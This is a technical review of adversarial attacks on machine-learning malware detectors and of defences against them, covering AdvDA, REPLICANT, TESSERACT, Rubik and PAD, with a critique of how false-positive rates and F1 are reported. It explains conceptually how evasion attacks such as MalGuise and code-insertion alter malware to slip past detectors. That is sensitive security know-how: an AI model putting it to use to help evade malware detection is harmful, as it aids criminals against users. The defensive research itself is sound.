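The detector, AdvDA, treats a program as a greyscale picture, with each byte as a pixel. One neural network summarises the picture in 512 numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the program is malicious, and a discriminator uses them to predict whether it is old or recent. Training adjusts the summary to make the classifier accurate while preventing the discriminator from telling old programs from recent ones. The summary then mostly describes traits that old and recent files share, so the detector can learn from thousands of older files without relying on patterns that have gone out of use.

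For each update, Li and colleagues trained the detector on files from March to May plus 500 labelled files from the current month, then tested it on the next month's files. This gave five tests, from August to December. They chose the 500 files at random from both malicious and benign files. If the sample matched the dataset's proportions, only about 115 to 145 would be malicious, or little more than one per family. With fewer labels, the threshold for a low FPR came so close to the highest possible score that the detector was useless.

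Even with 500 labels, the undefended detector caught only 70.3% of the next month's malware, averaged over the three FPRs. Li and colleagues call these FPRs typical for malware detectors, but they are 5 to 20 times the 0.1% that Nguyen and colleagues consider the maximum for production.

The two earlier studies reported only accuracy and F1, which made the weakness hard to see. For example, Li and Bertino's best version had an average accuracy of 82%, but a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 67% because the test sets had about twice as many benign files as malicious ones.

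### Two attacks and nine models

The feature-space attack changes the picture instead of the program. It uses a standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and assumes the attacker knows everything about the detector. It can make each pixel lighter or darker by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels in the weak version and up to 8 in the strong one. Making the matching changes to the program's bytes would almost always break it, so the altered pictures usually don't represent working malware.

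The problem-space attack, MalGuise, alters the control flow of real programs without changing their behaviour, and may make each file up to 5% larger. The attacker doesn't know how the detector works but can submit altered versions and see their scores. MalGuise's changes are larger than PGD's tiny ones, and occur in a few places rather than everywhere.

All the defences are forms of adversarial training. They differ in the attack they use and in which training files they alter.

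- Three PGD defences, based on *DART* (2024), a method for making domain-adapted classifiers robust, alter the 500 recent files. One leaves the older files alone, one alters them to cause as many wrong verdicts as possible, and one alters them to move the detector's predictions as far as possible from the original ones. Li and colleagues trained each with weak and with strong changes, which gave six models.
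- Two MalGuise defences alter either the recent malware alone or both the recent and the older malware.

With the undefended detector, this makes nine models, each trained separately for all five test months.

### The files that all nine models detect

Attack success normally leaves out files that a model missed before the attack, so a detector that catches only the most obvious malware can look robust. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the malware that all nine models flagged at a given FPR, which they call the common malware set. Every model then has to defend the same files. The set is small:

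| Test month | All malicious files | Common set at 0.5% FPR | Common set at 1% FPR | Common set at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1,613 | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 1,337 | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 1,444 | 85 | 332 | 482 |
| November | 1,210 | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 1,302 | 130 | 224 | 359 |
| Share of all five months | 100% | 9% | 19% | 31% |

The weakest model limits the size of the set because any file it misses is excluded. One of the nine models detects only 31.3% of unaltered malware on average. The remaining files are those that even this model detects, and they probably have high scores in the other models too. An attack has to lower those scores substantially, so the published success rates probably underestimate how often attacks succeed on malware in general.

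September's results are also imprecise because they rest on only 54 files. Each file accounts for almost two percentage points, and for an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, two standard deviations are about 13 points. The uncertainty is larger if several files belong to the same family. If the published averages weight each month equally, as they appear to, September's 54 files count as much as November's 257.

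### Attack success at 0.5%, 1% and 2%

PGD got every file in the common set past the undefended detector, in every month and at both attack strengths. Adapting the detector to new malware gave no protection against this attack. *REPLICANT* (2026) similarly found that adaptation and robustness were largely separate for Android detectors over three years.

The attack's success against the simplest PGD defence, which alters only the recent files, depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues used weak changes both to train this defence and to attack it. On average, the attack succeeded on 40% of files at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. The defence would have looked more than twice as good in a study that tested only at 2% as in one that tested only at 0.5%. With this many files, chance in the choice of malware makes the 40% uncertain by only four or five percentage points, which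 is too little to explain the trend.

The threshold's real effect is probably even larger. Any file that all nine models flag at an FPR of 0.5% is also in the common set at 2%, but the set at 2% adds many files with lower scores, which should be easier to disguise. If Li and colleagues had attacked the same files at all three FPRs, the success rate would probably have dropped from 40% to less than 18%.

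Altering the older files as well made the PGD defences much stronger. The weak attack then succeeded on only 2% to 5% of files on average, depending on the FPR. Li and colleagues think that small changes to every pixel exploit weaknesses common to old and recent files, so what the detector learns from old files also helps it with recent ones. The amount of altered data may matter too, since there are only 500 recent files and about 9,000 older ones.

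### Stronger attacks and different attacks

The protection mostly disappeared when the attacker changed the pixels more than the training had. The table shows results for the three models trained with weak changes, averaged over all months and FPRs. The last column is the clean detection rate multiplied by the share of strong attacks that failed. It is approximate because the clean detection rate covers all malware, while attack success covers only the common set.

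| Files altered in training | Clean detection | Success of weak PGD | Success of strong PGD | Detection under strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent only | 68.4% | 28.6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Recent and older, to cause wrong verdicts | 66.6% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 16% |
| Recent and older, to move the predictions | 69.0% | 3.7% | 86.7% | 9% |

If the test had included only the changes used in training, the last two models would have appeared to stop about 96% of attacks. Doan and colleagues' networks for EMBER and SOREL-20M had the same weakness.

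Training with strong changes reduced the strong attack's success rate to 12.1% or 15.6% when the altered files included the older ones. When only the recent files were altered, the success rate was still 79.5%. All three models had lower clean detection rates than the undefended model, between 57.5% and 60.1% compared with 70.3%.

The most robust of these models would detect about 51% of malware under the strong attack, while the undefended detector would detect none. But the robust model also misses 13 percentage points more of the unaltered malware, so it detects more malware overall only if attackers alter more than about a fifth of their files this way. Nobody has shown that attackers can do this, since PGD alters pictures, not programs.

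Models trained on one attack were not robust to the other. PGD got every file past both models trained on MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded on 10.2% to 15.0% of files against the six models trained on PGD, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. The MalGuise success rates vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 7 to 14 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm from PGD training would be undetectable.

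The failure of PGD training against MalGuise matters more in practice, because MalGuise produces files that a criminal could use. Doan and colleagues' argument that robustness to altered features extends to altered programs doesn't guarantee robustness to MalGuise, because a few large edits to a program can easily change some pixels by more than the 8 brightness levels used in training.

Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors together, one trained against each attack, and flagging a file if either detector flags it. They have not tested this, and they note that it could affect the FPR. If both detectors have an FPR of 0.5% and raise their false alarms on different files, the pair has an FPR of 1%. Bringing that back to 0.5% would mean setting each detector to an FPR of about 0.25%. Both would then detect less unaltered malware and, judging by the trend from 2% to 0.5%, would probably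 be easier to evade.

### Why MalGuise did so badly against the undefended detector

An attack success rate of 12.9% is very low for MalGuise. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced the attack, reports success rates above 95% in most cases. To check that their copy of the attack worked, Li and colleagues ran it on a MalConv model from that paper, and it succeeded on more than 90% of files at an FPR of 1%.

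They suggest two reasons. The image network has learned to recognise large patterns, so it may ignore a few local changes, and adaptation may remove more of the detail. The size of the pictures could also contribute. Li and Bertino shrank theirs to 56 by 56 pixels, which leaves one pixel for about 160 bytes of a 500 KB program. If Li and colleagues did the same, many small changes would nearly vanish before they reached the detector.

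The experiment can't separate these explanations. Comparing AdvDA with an ordinary picture-based detector, trained on the same files without adaptation, would show whether adaptation makes a difference. The comparison with MalConv also favours AdvDA, because the common set contains only malware that AdvDA and its eight defended versions all flag. Nothing ensured that MalConv's scores for those files were equally high.

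### A cheap defence and an expensive one

Both MalGuise defences lowered the attack success rate, but they affected clean detection very differently. The table uses the same averages and approximation as before.

| Malware altered in training | Clean detection | Success of MalGuise | Detection under MalGuise | Computing time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 70.3% | 12.9% | 61% | 0.24 hours |
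| Recent only | 70.0% | 5.1% | 66% | 0.76 hours |
| Recent and older | 31.3% | 3.2% | 30% | 18.4 hours |

The model with the lowest attack success rate is by far the worst detector. Its detection rate on unaltered malware is 32 to 44 percentage points lower than the undefended model's, depending on the FPR. Even when the attacker alters every file, it catches only about half as much malware as the undefended model. The two models would do equally badly only if MalGuise succeeded on 57% of the files the undefended model detects. The measured rate is 12.9%. The true rate is probably higher, because the common set leaves out the easier targets, but it would have to be more than four times as high.

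Its attack success rate is also only slightly lower than that of the less resource-intensive defence. In September at an FPR of 0.5%, the difference between 5.1% and 3.2% would be a single file.

Li and colleagues conclude that altering older malware is counterproductive against MalGuise, because each alteration is specific to one program and the detector learns little from it about others. Another possible cause is that the altered versions replaced the originals in training, leaving the detector little ordinary malware to learn from. The defence that altered only recent files also replaced the originals of those files, but it kept about 3,000 unaltered older ones. In Lucas and colleagues' GreedyBlock training, only one file in eight was altered, and the best model lost almost no clean detection. Training on the altered older files together with their originals would show whether the replacement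 was the cause.

The compute-intensive defence takes 77 times as long to train as the undefended detector. Almost all of that time goes into attacking the older malware, even with 30 processes running in parallel. Eighteen hours a month is practical for an antivirus company, and far less than the 11 days that Lucas and colleagues' faster method takes. The lost detection is therefore a much better reason to reject this defence than the training time.

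On average, the defence loses only 0.3 points of clean detection and gains about five points under attack. With those averages, it would detect more malware overall than the undefended detector if attackers altered more than about 6% of their malware with MalGuise. But at individual FPRs, its clean detection differs from the undefended detector's by up to four points. If it lost four points and attack success stayed the same, attackers would have to alter about 70% of their malware before the defence improved overall detection.

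An earlier experiment supports the idea that a few recent examples are enough. Li, Iyengar and colleagues disguised September's malware with an obfuscation tool that the detector had not been trained on. When they added 20 programs disguised the same way to the 100 ordinary August programs used in the update, accuracy on the September files improved by 11%. But as with the defence described above, the training and the test used the same tool, so neither result shows how well the detector would perform against a new one.

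### The benign files behind the thresholds

Li and colleagues set the thresholds on benign files held out from the older part of the data, so the test files don't influence the choice. They don't report how many files they used, but their division of the data suggests about 2,000 for each threshold, since half of the 16,000 benign files belong to the older part and a quarter of that part is for testing.

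| Target FPR | Benign files above the threshold | Relative error of the threshold's FPR | False alarms expected on 4,000 test files | Relative error of the realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 32% | 20 | 39% |
| 1% | 20 | 22% | 40 | 27% |
| 2% | 40 | 16% | 80 | 19% |

At all three thresholds, the expected number of errors is well below the 100 that Nguyen and colleagues' rule requires. The malware proportions listed in an appendix would imply only about 1,600 benign files, but they are probably a mistake, because they match the figures Li and Bertino gave for a different version of the data.

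An error of 32% in the FPR is large enough to affect the results. For the simplest PGD defence, doubling the FPR from 0.5% to 1% lowered the attack success rate by 13 points. At that rate, a typical chance error in the threshold would move the 40% by about five points. Each model also has its own ten highest-scoring benign files, so two models with the same target FPR could easily have realised FPRs of 0.4% and 0.6%, which would favour the second.

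Li and colleagues set aside another 4,000 benign files for the monthly tests. These files could have shown which models exceeded their target FPR, but Li and colleagues don't report the realised FPR for any model or month. They assumed that harmless software doesn't change over time and divided the undated files at random, so the benign files in the December test are no newer than the ones used to set the threshold. The tests therefore could not have shown whether harmless software changes over time.

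Other studies have found that harmless software does change. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) drew that conclusion from a rising number of false alarms. Monthly retraining does not fully prevent the FPR from drifting. When Canale retrained a detector every month on the BODMAS collection with a target FPR of 0.1%, the realised FPR ranged from 0.03% to 0.34% in the months he lists. If the FPR of Li and colleagues' detector exceeded its target by the same factor as in the worst of those months, 3.4, a threshold set for 0.5% would give an FPR of 1.7%.

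The source of the benign files may be a bigger problem than their age. Like the Adobe classifier that Anderson and Roth tested, this detector may have learned to recognise Microsoft's own software. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), which introduced MalConv, also describes this risk. In Canale's experiments, a MalConv model had an FPR of 0.09% on benign files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% on those built with a set of tools missing from its training data. The picture-based detector also reads raw bytes, so it may well react the same way to harmless programs from small developers.

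EMBER2024 lists about 25,000 benign files a week for the same months, up to December 2024. Someone with access to VirusTotal could download the Windows programs among them, score them with each month's detector and count the false positives. One week's files would be enough to measure an FPR of 0.5% to within about 10% of its value.

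## Android detectors tested over three years

Li and colleagues' harmless programs had no dates, but Android researchers have millions of harmless and malicious apps that do. Most come from AndroZoo, a public archive at the University of Luxembourg that also lists antivirus verdicts. Researchers can use it to track a detector's performance over years, but they usually report F1 scores, which are a poor measure of false alarms.

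### Rules for a fair test over time

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, sampled 129,728 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2016 and proposed three rules for testing on such data:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same months.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of malware. They chose 10%, since estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

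They applied the rules to two well-known detectors. Drebin is a linear model that reads a list of an app's permissions, function calls and similar traits. MaMaDroid is a random forest that looks at which functions call which others. Their F1 scores depended heavily on how the apps were split:

| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 91% | 83% |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 58% | 32% |
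| Random split, 90% malware | 98% | 97% |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 94% | 96% |

A random split inflates the score because the training data then include some members of almost every malware family in the test, including families that appeared later. Taking the harmless apps from different months than the malware also raised MaMaDroid's score, from 32% to 65%, probably because the detector had partly learned to tell old apps from new ones.

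When 90% of the test apps are malware, the scores barely fall over time. A detector that flags every app would have an F1 of 94.7% on such a test, so Drebin's 94% is not evidence that it works. When 10% of the apps are malware, flagging every app gives an F1 of only 18.2%.

To compare detectors over a longer period, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call area under time (AUT). For monthly scores f₁ to f_N, it is

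AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

AUT is an average of the monthly scores in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. Scores of 90%, 60% and 30% give an AUT of 60%, and so do three months at 60%, so the curve is still worth plotting.

Over 24 months, the AUT of F1 was 58% for Drebin, 32% for MaMaDroid and 64% for a neural network that reads Drebin's features. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1 of the three, up to 99%, but that score came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

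The formula works for any monthly measure, including the detection rate at a fixed FPR.

### A higher F1 with 15 times as many false alarms

Pendlebury and colleagues also tried to raise F1 by increasing the share of malware in the training data. Their error counts show where the improvement came from. The FPRs below are estimates that assume about 65,000 harmless apps in the two test years, an assumption consistent with the number of apps they list for retraining.

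| Detector | Malware in training | False alarms | Missed malware | AUT of F1 | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 274 | 5,689 | 32% | 0.4% |
| MaMaDroid | 50% | 4,160 | 2,689 | 53% | 6.4% |
| Drebin | 10% | 965 | 3,851 | 58% | 1.5% |
| Drebin | 50% | 3,728 | 1,793 | 64% | 5.7% |
| Neural network | 10% | 968 | 3,291 | 64% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | 25% | 2,284 | 2,346 | 65% | 3.5% |

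MaMaDroid's F1 rose by 21 points. It caught 3,000 more malicious apps but raised 3,886 more false alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues argue that changing the training mix can improve the shape of the boundary between the classes, which moving a threshold can't do. The table doesn't show whether they are right, because a lower threshold would also have produced more false alarms and fewer misses.

In one setting, they looked for the highest detection rate with an FPR of at most 5%, measured on the last four months of the training year, which led to the 50% mixes in the table. Both detectors probably exceeded the 5% limit on the later apps.

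Retraining on recent apps helped more. When operators labelled the 1% of apps that Drebin classified with the least confidence each month, a total of 709 over two years, its AUT rose from 58% to 71%. Labelling 10% of the apps gave 80%, and labelling all of them gave 82%. Pendlebury and colleagues don't list false alarms for these versions. Their extended study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

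### Five ways of maintaining a detector

*REPLICANT*, from August 2026, extends this kind of test to detectors under attack. The researchers used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, 10% of them malicious. They trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022, then tested them month by month through 2024.

The attack copies small pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one without changing the malicious app's original behaviour. The attacker finds which pieces to add by trial and error. In one version, the attacker sees the detector's scores, and in the other, only the detector's verdicts.

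The study compared five ways of maintaining the detectors:

- The operators train the detector once and never update it.
- They label the 400 apps that the detector is least sure about each month and retrain it on them.
- They harden the detector through 15 rounds of adversarial training before using it, but never update it. In each round they train a new attacker against the current detector to produce the altered apps.
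- They harden the detector in the same way and then add 400 newly labelled apps a month.
- They do all of this, but each month they also run a round of attacks on the newly collected malware and include the altered apps in the update.

The table gives the averages over the seven detectors and all test months.

| Maintenance | F1 | Attack success, attacker sees scores | Attack success, attacker sees verdicts |
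|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly labels | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then monthly labels | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then monthly labels and attacked apps | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Without updates, the detectors became nearly useless. Their average F1 was 80.4% in the first month, but over the whole period it was only 8.5 points above the score for flagging every app. Those trained on 2021 apps missed 64% of the malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024, so by 2024 most malware authors would not have needed to alter their apps to evade detection.

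Hardening lowered the first month's F1 to 74.8% but slightly raised the average over the whole period. Performance still decayed, so although attacks on the hardened detector succeeded only 0.1% of the time, it misses most new malware even without an attack.

Updating the detectors with monthly labels restored much of the F1 score but made the hardened detectors less robust to altered malware, probably because the updates contained only unaltered apps. Adding newly attacked apps to the updates almost eliminated this loss of robustness and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with monthly labels alone.

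The attack also became easier as the detectors aged. An attacker who saw only verdicts got 70% of malware from the training year past undefended detectors, and 95% of malware from three years later. Both figures count only malware that the detectors flagged before the attack. The newer malware probably scored closer to the threshold, so it needed less disguise.

### Attackers who learn something new

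The 0.6% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers trained the attackers in the detector's first year and then kept them fixed. In another experiment, attackers with full access got 9.9% of malware past the hardened detectors, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attackers. An attacker who retrained every month, as the defender does, would probably do better than 0.6%.

The effect of hardening also depends on how the attack used in training searches for alterations. The researchers hardened a second set of detectors with an older attack, which always picks the piece of code that lowers the score most. Against these detectors, the older attack succeeded on 35.6% of malware and the learned attack on 62.4%. Against detectors hardened with the learned attack, the older attack succeeded on 16.3% and the learned attack on 9.9%. The learned attack tries many different combinations during training,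 so the detector is trained on a wider range of altered apps.

Even this robustness mostly disappeared when attackers gained new ways to alter apps. The researchers hardened detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. Attackers limited to the same half got 8.7% of malware past these detectors. The researchers then gave attackers the rest in steps, and the share rose to 91.3% with the full set. For detectors hardened with the older attack, the attackers' success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

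Harmless apps supply nearly unlimited code, so a real attacker can easily find pieces of code that the defender never used. The defender would therefore have to keep collecting new pieces as well as new malware. *REPLICANT*'s three-year experiment does not test this, because its attackers never receive new pieces.

### What an F1 of 49% leaves open

*REPLICANT* neither fixes nor reports an FPR. Its F1 scores are more informative than scores on balanced data, where a false alarm costs very little, but they are still compatible with very different detectors. With 10% malware there are nine harmless apps for each malicious one, so for a detection rate D and an FPR of F,

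F1 = 2D / (1 + D + 9F).

If the best-maintained detectors' average of 49% were the result of a single test, any of the following detectors could have produced it. The last two columns are for 100,000 apps, 10,000 of them malicious.

| FPR | Detection rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 32.7% | 90 | 97% |
| 1% | 35.4% | 900 | 80% |
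| 5% | 47.1% | 4,500 | 51% |
| 10% | 61.7% | 9,000 | 41% |
| 23.1% | 100% | 20,816 | 32% |

An app store that blocks apps automatically could use the detector in the second row but not the one in the fifth. The detection rate under attack is just as uncertain. With an attack success rate of 0.6%, it could be anywhere from 32% to 99%.

The small difference in F1 between monthly labels with and without attacked apps is hard to interpret for the same reason. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase false alarms. At an F1 of 49%, a one-point rise in FPR offsets a rise of about 2.9 points in the detection rate, so the detectors trained on attacked apps could raise many more false alarms with almost no change in F1.

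A study that reports both error rates suggests which rows are more plausible. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. These are their averages for LightGBM:

| Test apps | F1 | Missed malware | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

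F1 fell sharply because the detector missed more malware, while false alarms became slightly rarer. With 10% malware, the error rates in the last row would give an F1 of about 49%, so *REPLICANT*'s detectors may have a similar FPR. But its seven detectors differ from this one, and regular retraining could change the balance between missed malware and false alarms. An FPR of 1.3% is too high for production, and reaching 0.1% would lower the detection rate further.

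*REPLICANT*'s dataset is large enough for a stricter test. If the apps are spread evenly over the four years, the last three contain about 150,000 harmless apps, which would produce about 150 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. That is only about four false alarms a month, so the researchers could measure the overall FPR at that threshold but not how it changes from month to month.

### Which models and features make adversarial training work

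Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors to find out when hardening succeeds. Their framework, Rubik, varies the dataset, the features, the model, the attack used in training and the share of malware it alters. Malware made up about 10% of each dataset.

The effect of hardening detectors with PGD, a feature-space attack, depended heavily on the type of model. A neural network's F1 on unaltered apps stayed at 88.9% when the attack could change up to 80 features per app. A linear model's F1 fell from 86.1% to 76.2% with up to 65 changes, and to 72.6% with up to 100. A linear model has only one weight per feature, so adjusting it to catch altered malware can easily change how it classifies ordinary apps. Altering a larger share of the training malware usually made the detectors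 more robust, but it also lowered the linear model's F1 on unaltered apps further.

The features mattered as much. Drebin uses 10,000 features, most of them absent from any given app, while the more compact RAMDA uses 379. The table shows how much adversarial training raised the neural network's robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid attacks satisfy the constraints of real apps, while JSMA is a feature-space attack.

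| Attack used in training | Features | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 10,000 | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| EvadeDroid | 10,000 | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| JSMA | 10,000 | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| PK-Greedy | 379 | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| EvadeDroid | 379 | 86.0% | 84.8% |

With 10,000 features, training on one realistic attack gave almost no protection against the other, probably because the two attacks change different features and training on one leaves the other's features unprotected. The attacks overlap more when there are only 379 features. Bostani and colleagues found that hardening worked best when the training attack changed the same features that attackers later changed. With 10,000 features, training on JSMA, an unrealistic attack, gave broader protection than training on either realistic attack, so realistic training examples don't guarantee better protection.

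They recommend compact features for this reason, but these also make the detector less accurate on ordinary apps. Before any hardening, the neural network's F1 was 82.8% with RAMDA and 88.9% with Drebin. These scores don't show how much of the six-point difference comes from false alarms.

Detectors usually did better on one of the two datasets, both with and without an attack. Bostani and colleagues attribute this to a clearer separation between its malicious and harmless apps. The labeling rule may also have contributed. That dataset counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, while the other requires only four, and a stricter rule leaves out more doubtful cases, as with EMBER.

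Small differences between settings mean little here. A decision tree's robust accuracy was 58.1% with a limit of 50 changed features, 18.8% with a limit of 55 and 49.2% with a limit of 60. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random numbers used in training instead of averaging repeated runs, so chance could explain these swings. They also tried to minimise differences between training and test apps, so their results don't show how long the robustness would last.

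### A robust defence under a better attack

PAD is the defence that Tian and colleagues added to their Windows detector. In earlier Android tests, a detector with PAD kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 attacks that could change any number of features, so at most 16.55% of altered malware got through. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) re-tested PAD with a new attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*.

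Most Android features are either present or absent, but standard attacks calculate fractional changes and then round them, which can undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's version rounds the most important changes first and checks the detector after each one, so it can stop as soon as the app evades detection.

| Detector | FPR | Missed malware, no attack | Attack success, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
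|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.13% | 2.13% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained on several attacks | 9.61% | 0.77% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD | 10.43% | 0.81% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

The new attack got 36% of malicious apps past PAD by changing at most ten features, and almost all of them when there was no limit. When the attacker didn't know about PAD's second model, which flags apps that seem altered, only 3.3% got through. These are feature-space attacks, so the success rate on real malware could be lower.

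Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report the FPRs but don't set them to a common value. Neither do *REPLICANT*, Haque and colleagues, or Bostani and colleagues. Pendlebury and colleagues come closest, with the 5% ceiling on validation data. Both defended detectors in the table have more than three times the undefended network's FPR. Lowering the undefended network's threshold would also make it harder to evade, but probably not enough to bring its 94.8% down to 36.3%.

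About half of the test apps were malicious. Without an attack, PAD's F1 on them was 94.7%, compared with 97.4% for the undefended network. If only 10% of apps were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, PAD's F1 would be 67.7% and the undefended network's would be 86.6%. On 100,000 apps with that share of malware, PAD would catch 132 more unaltered malicious apps than the undefended network but raise 6,570 more false alarms, or about 50 for each additional catch.
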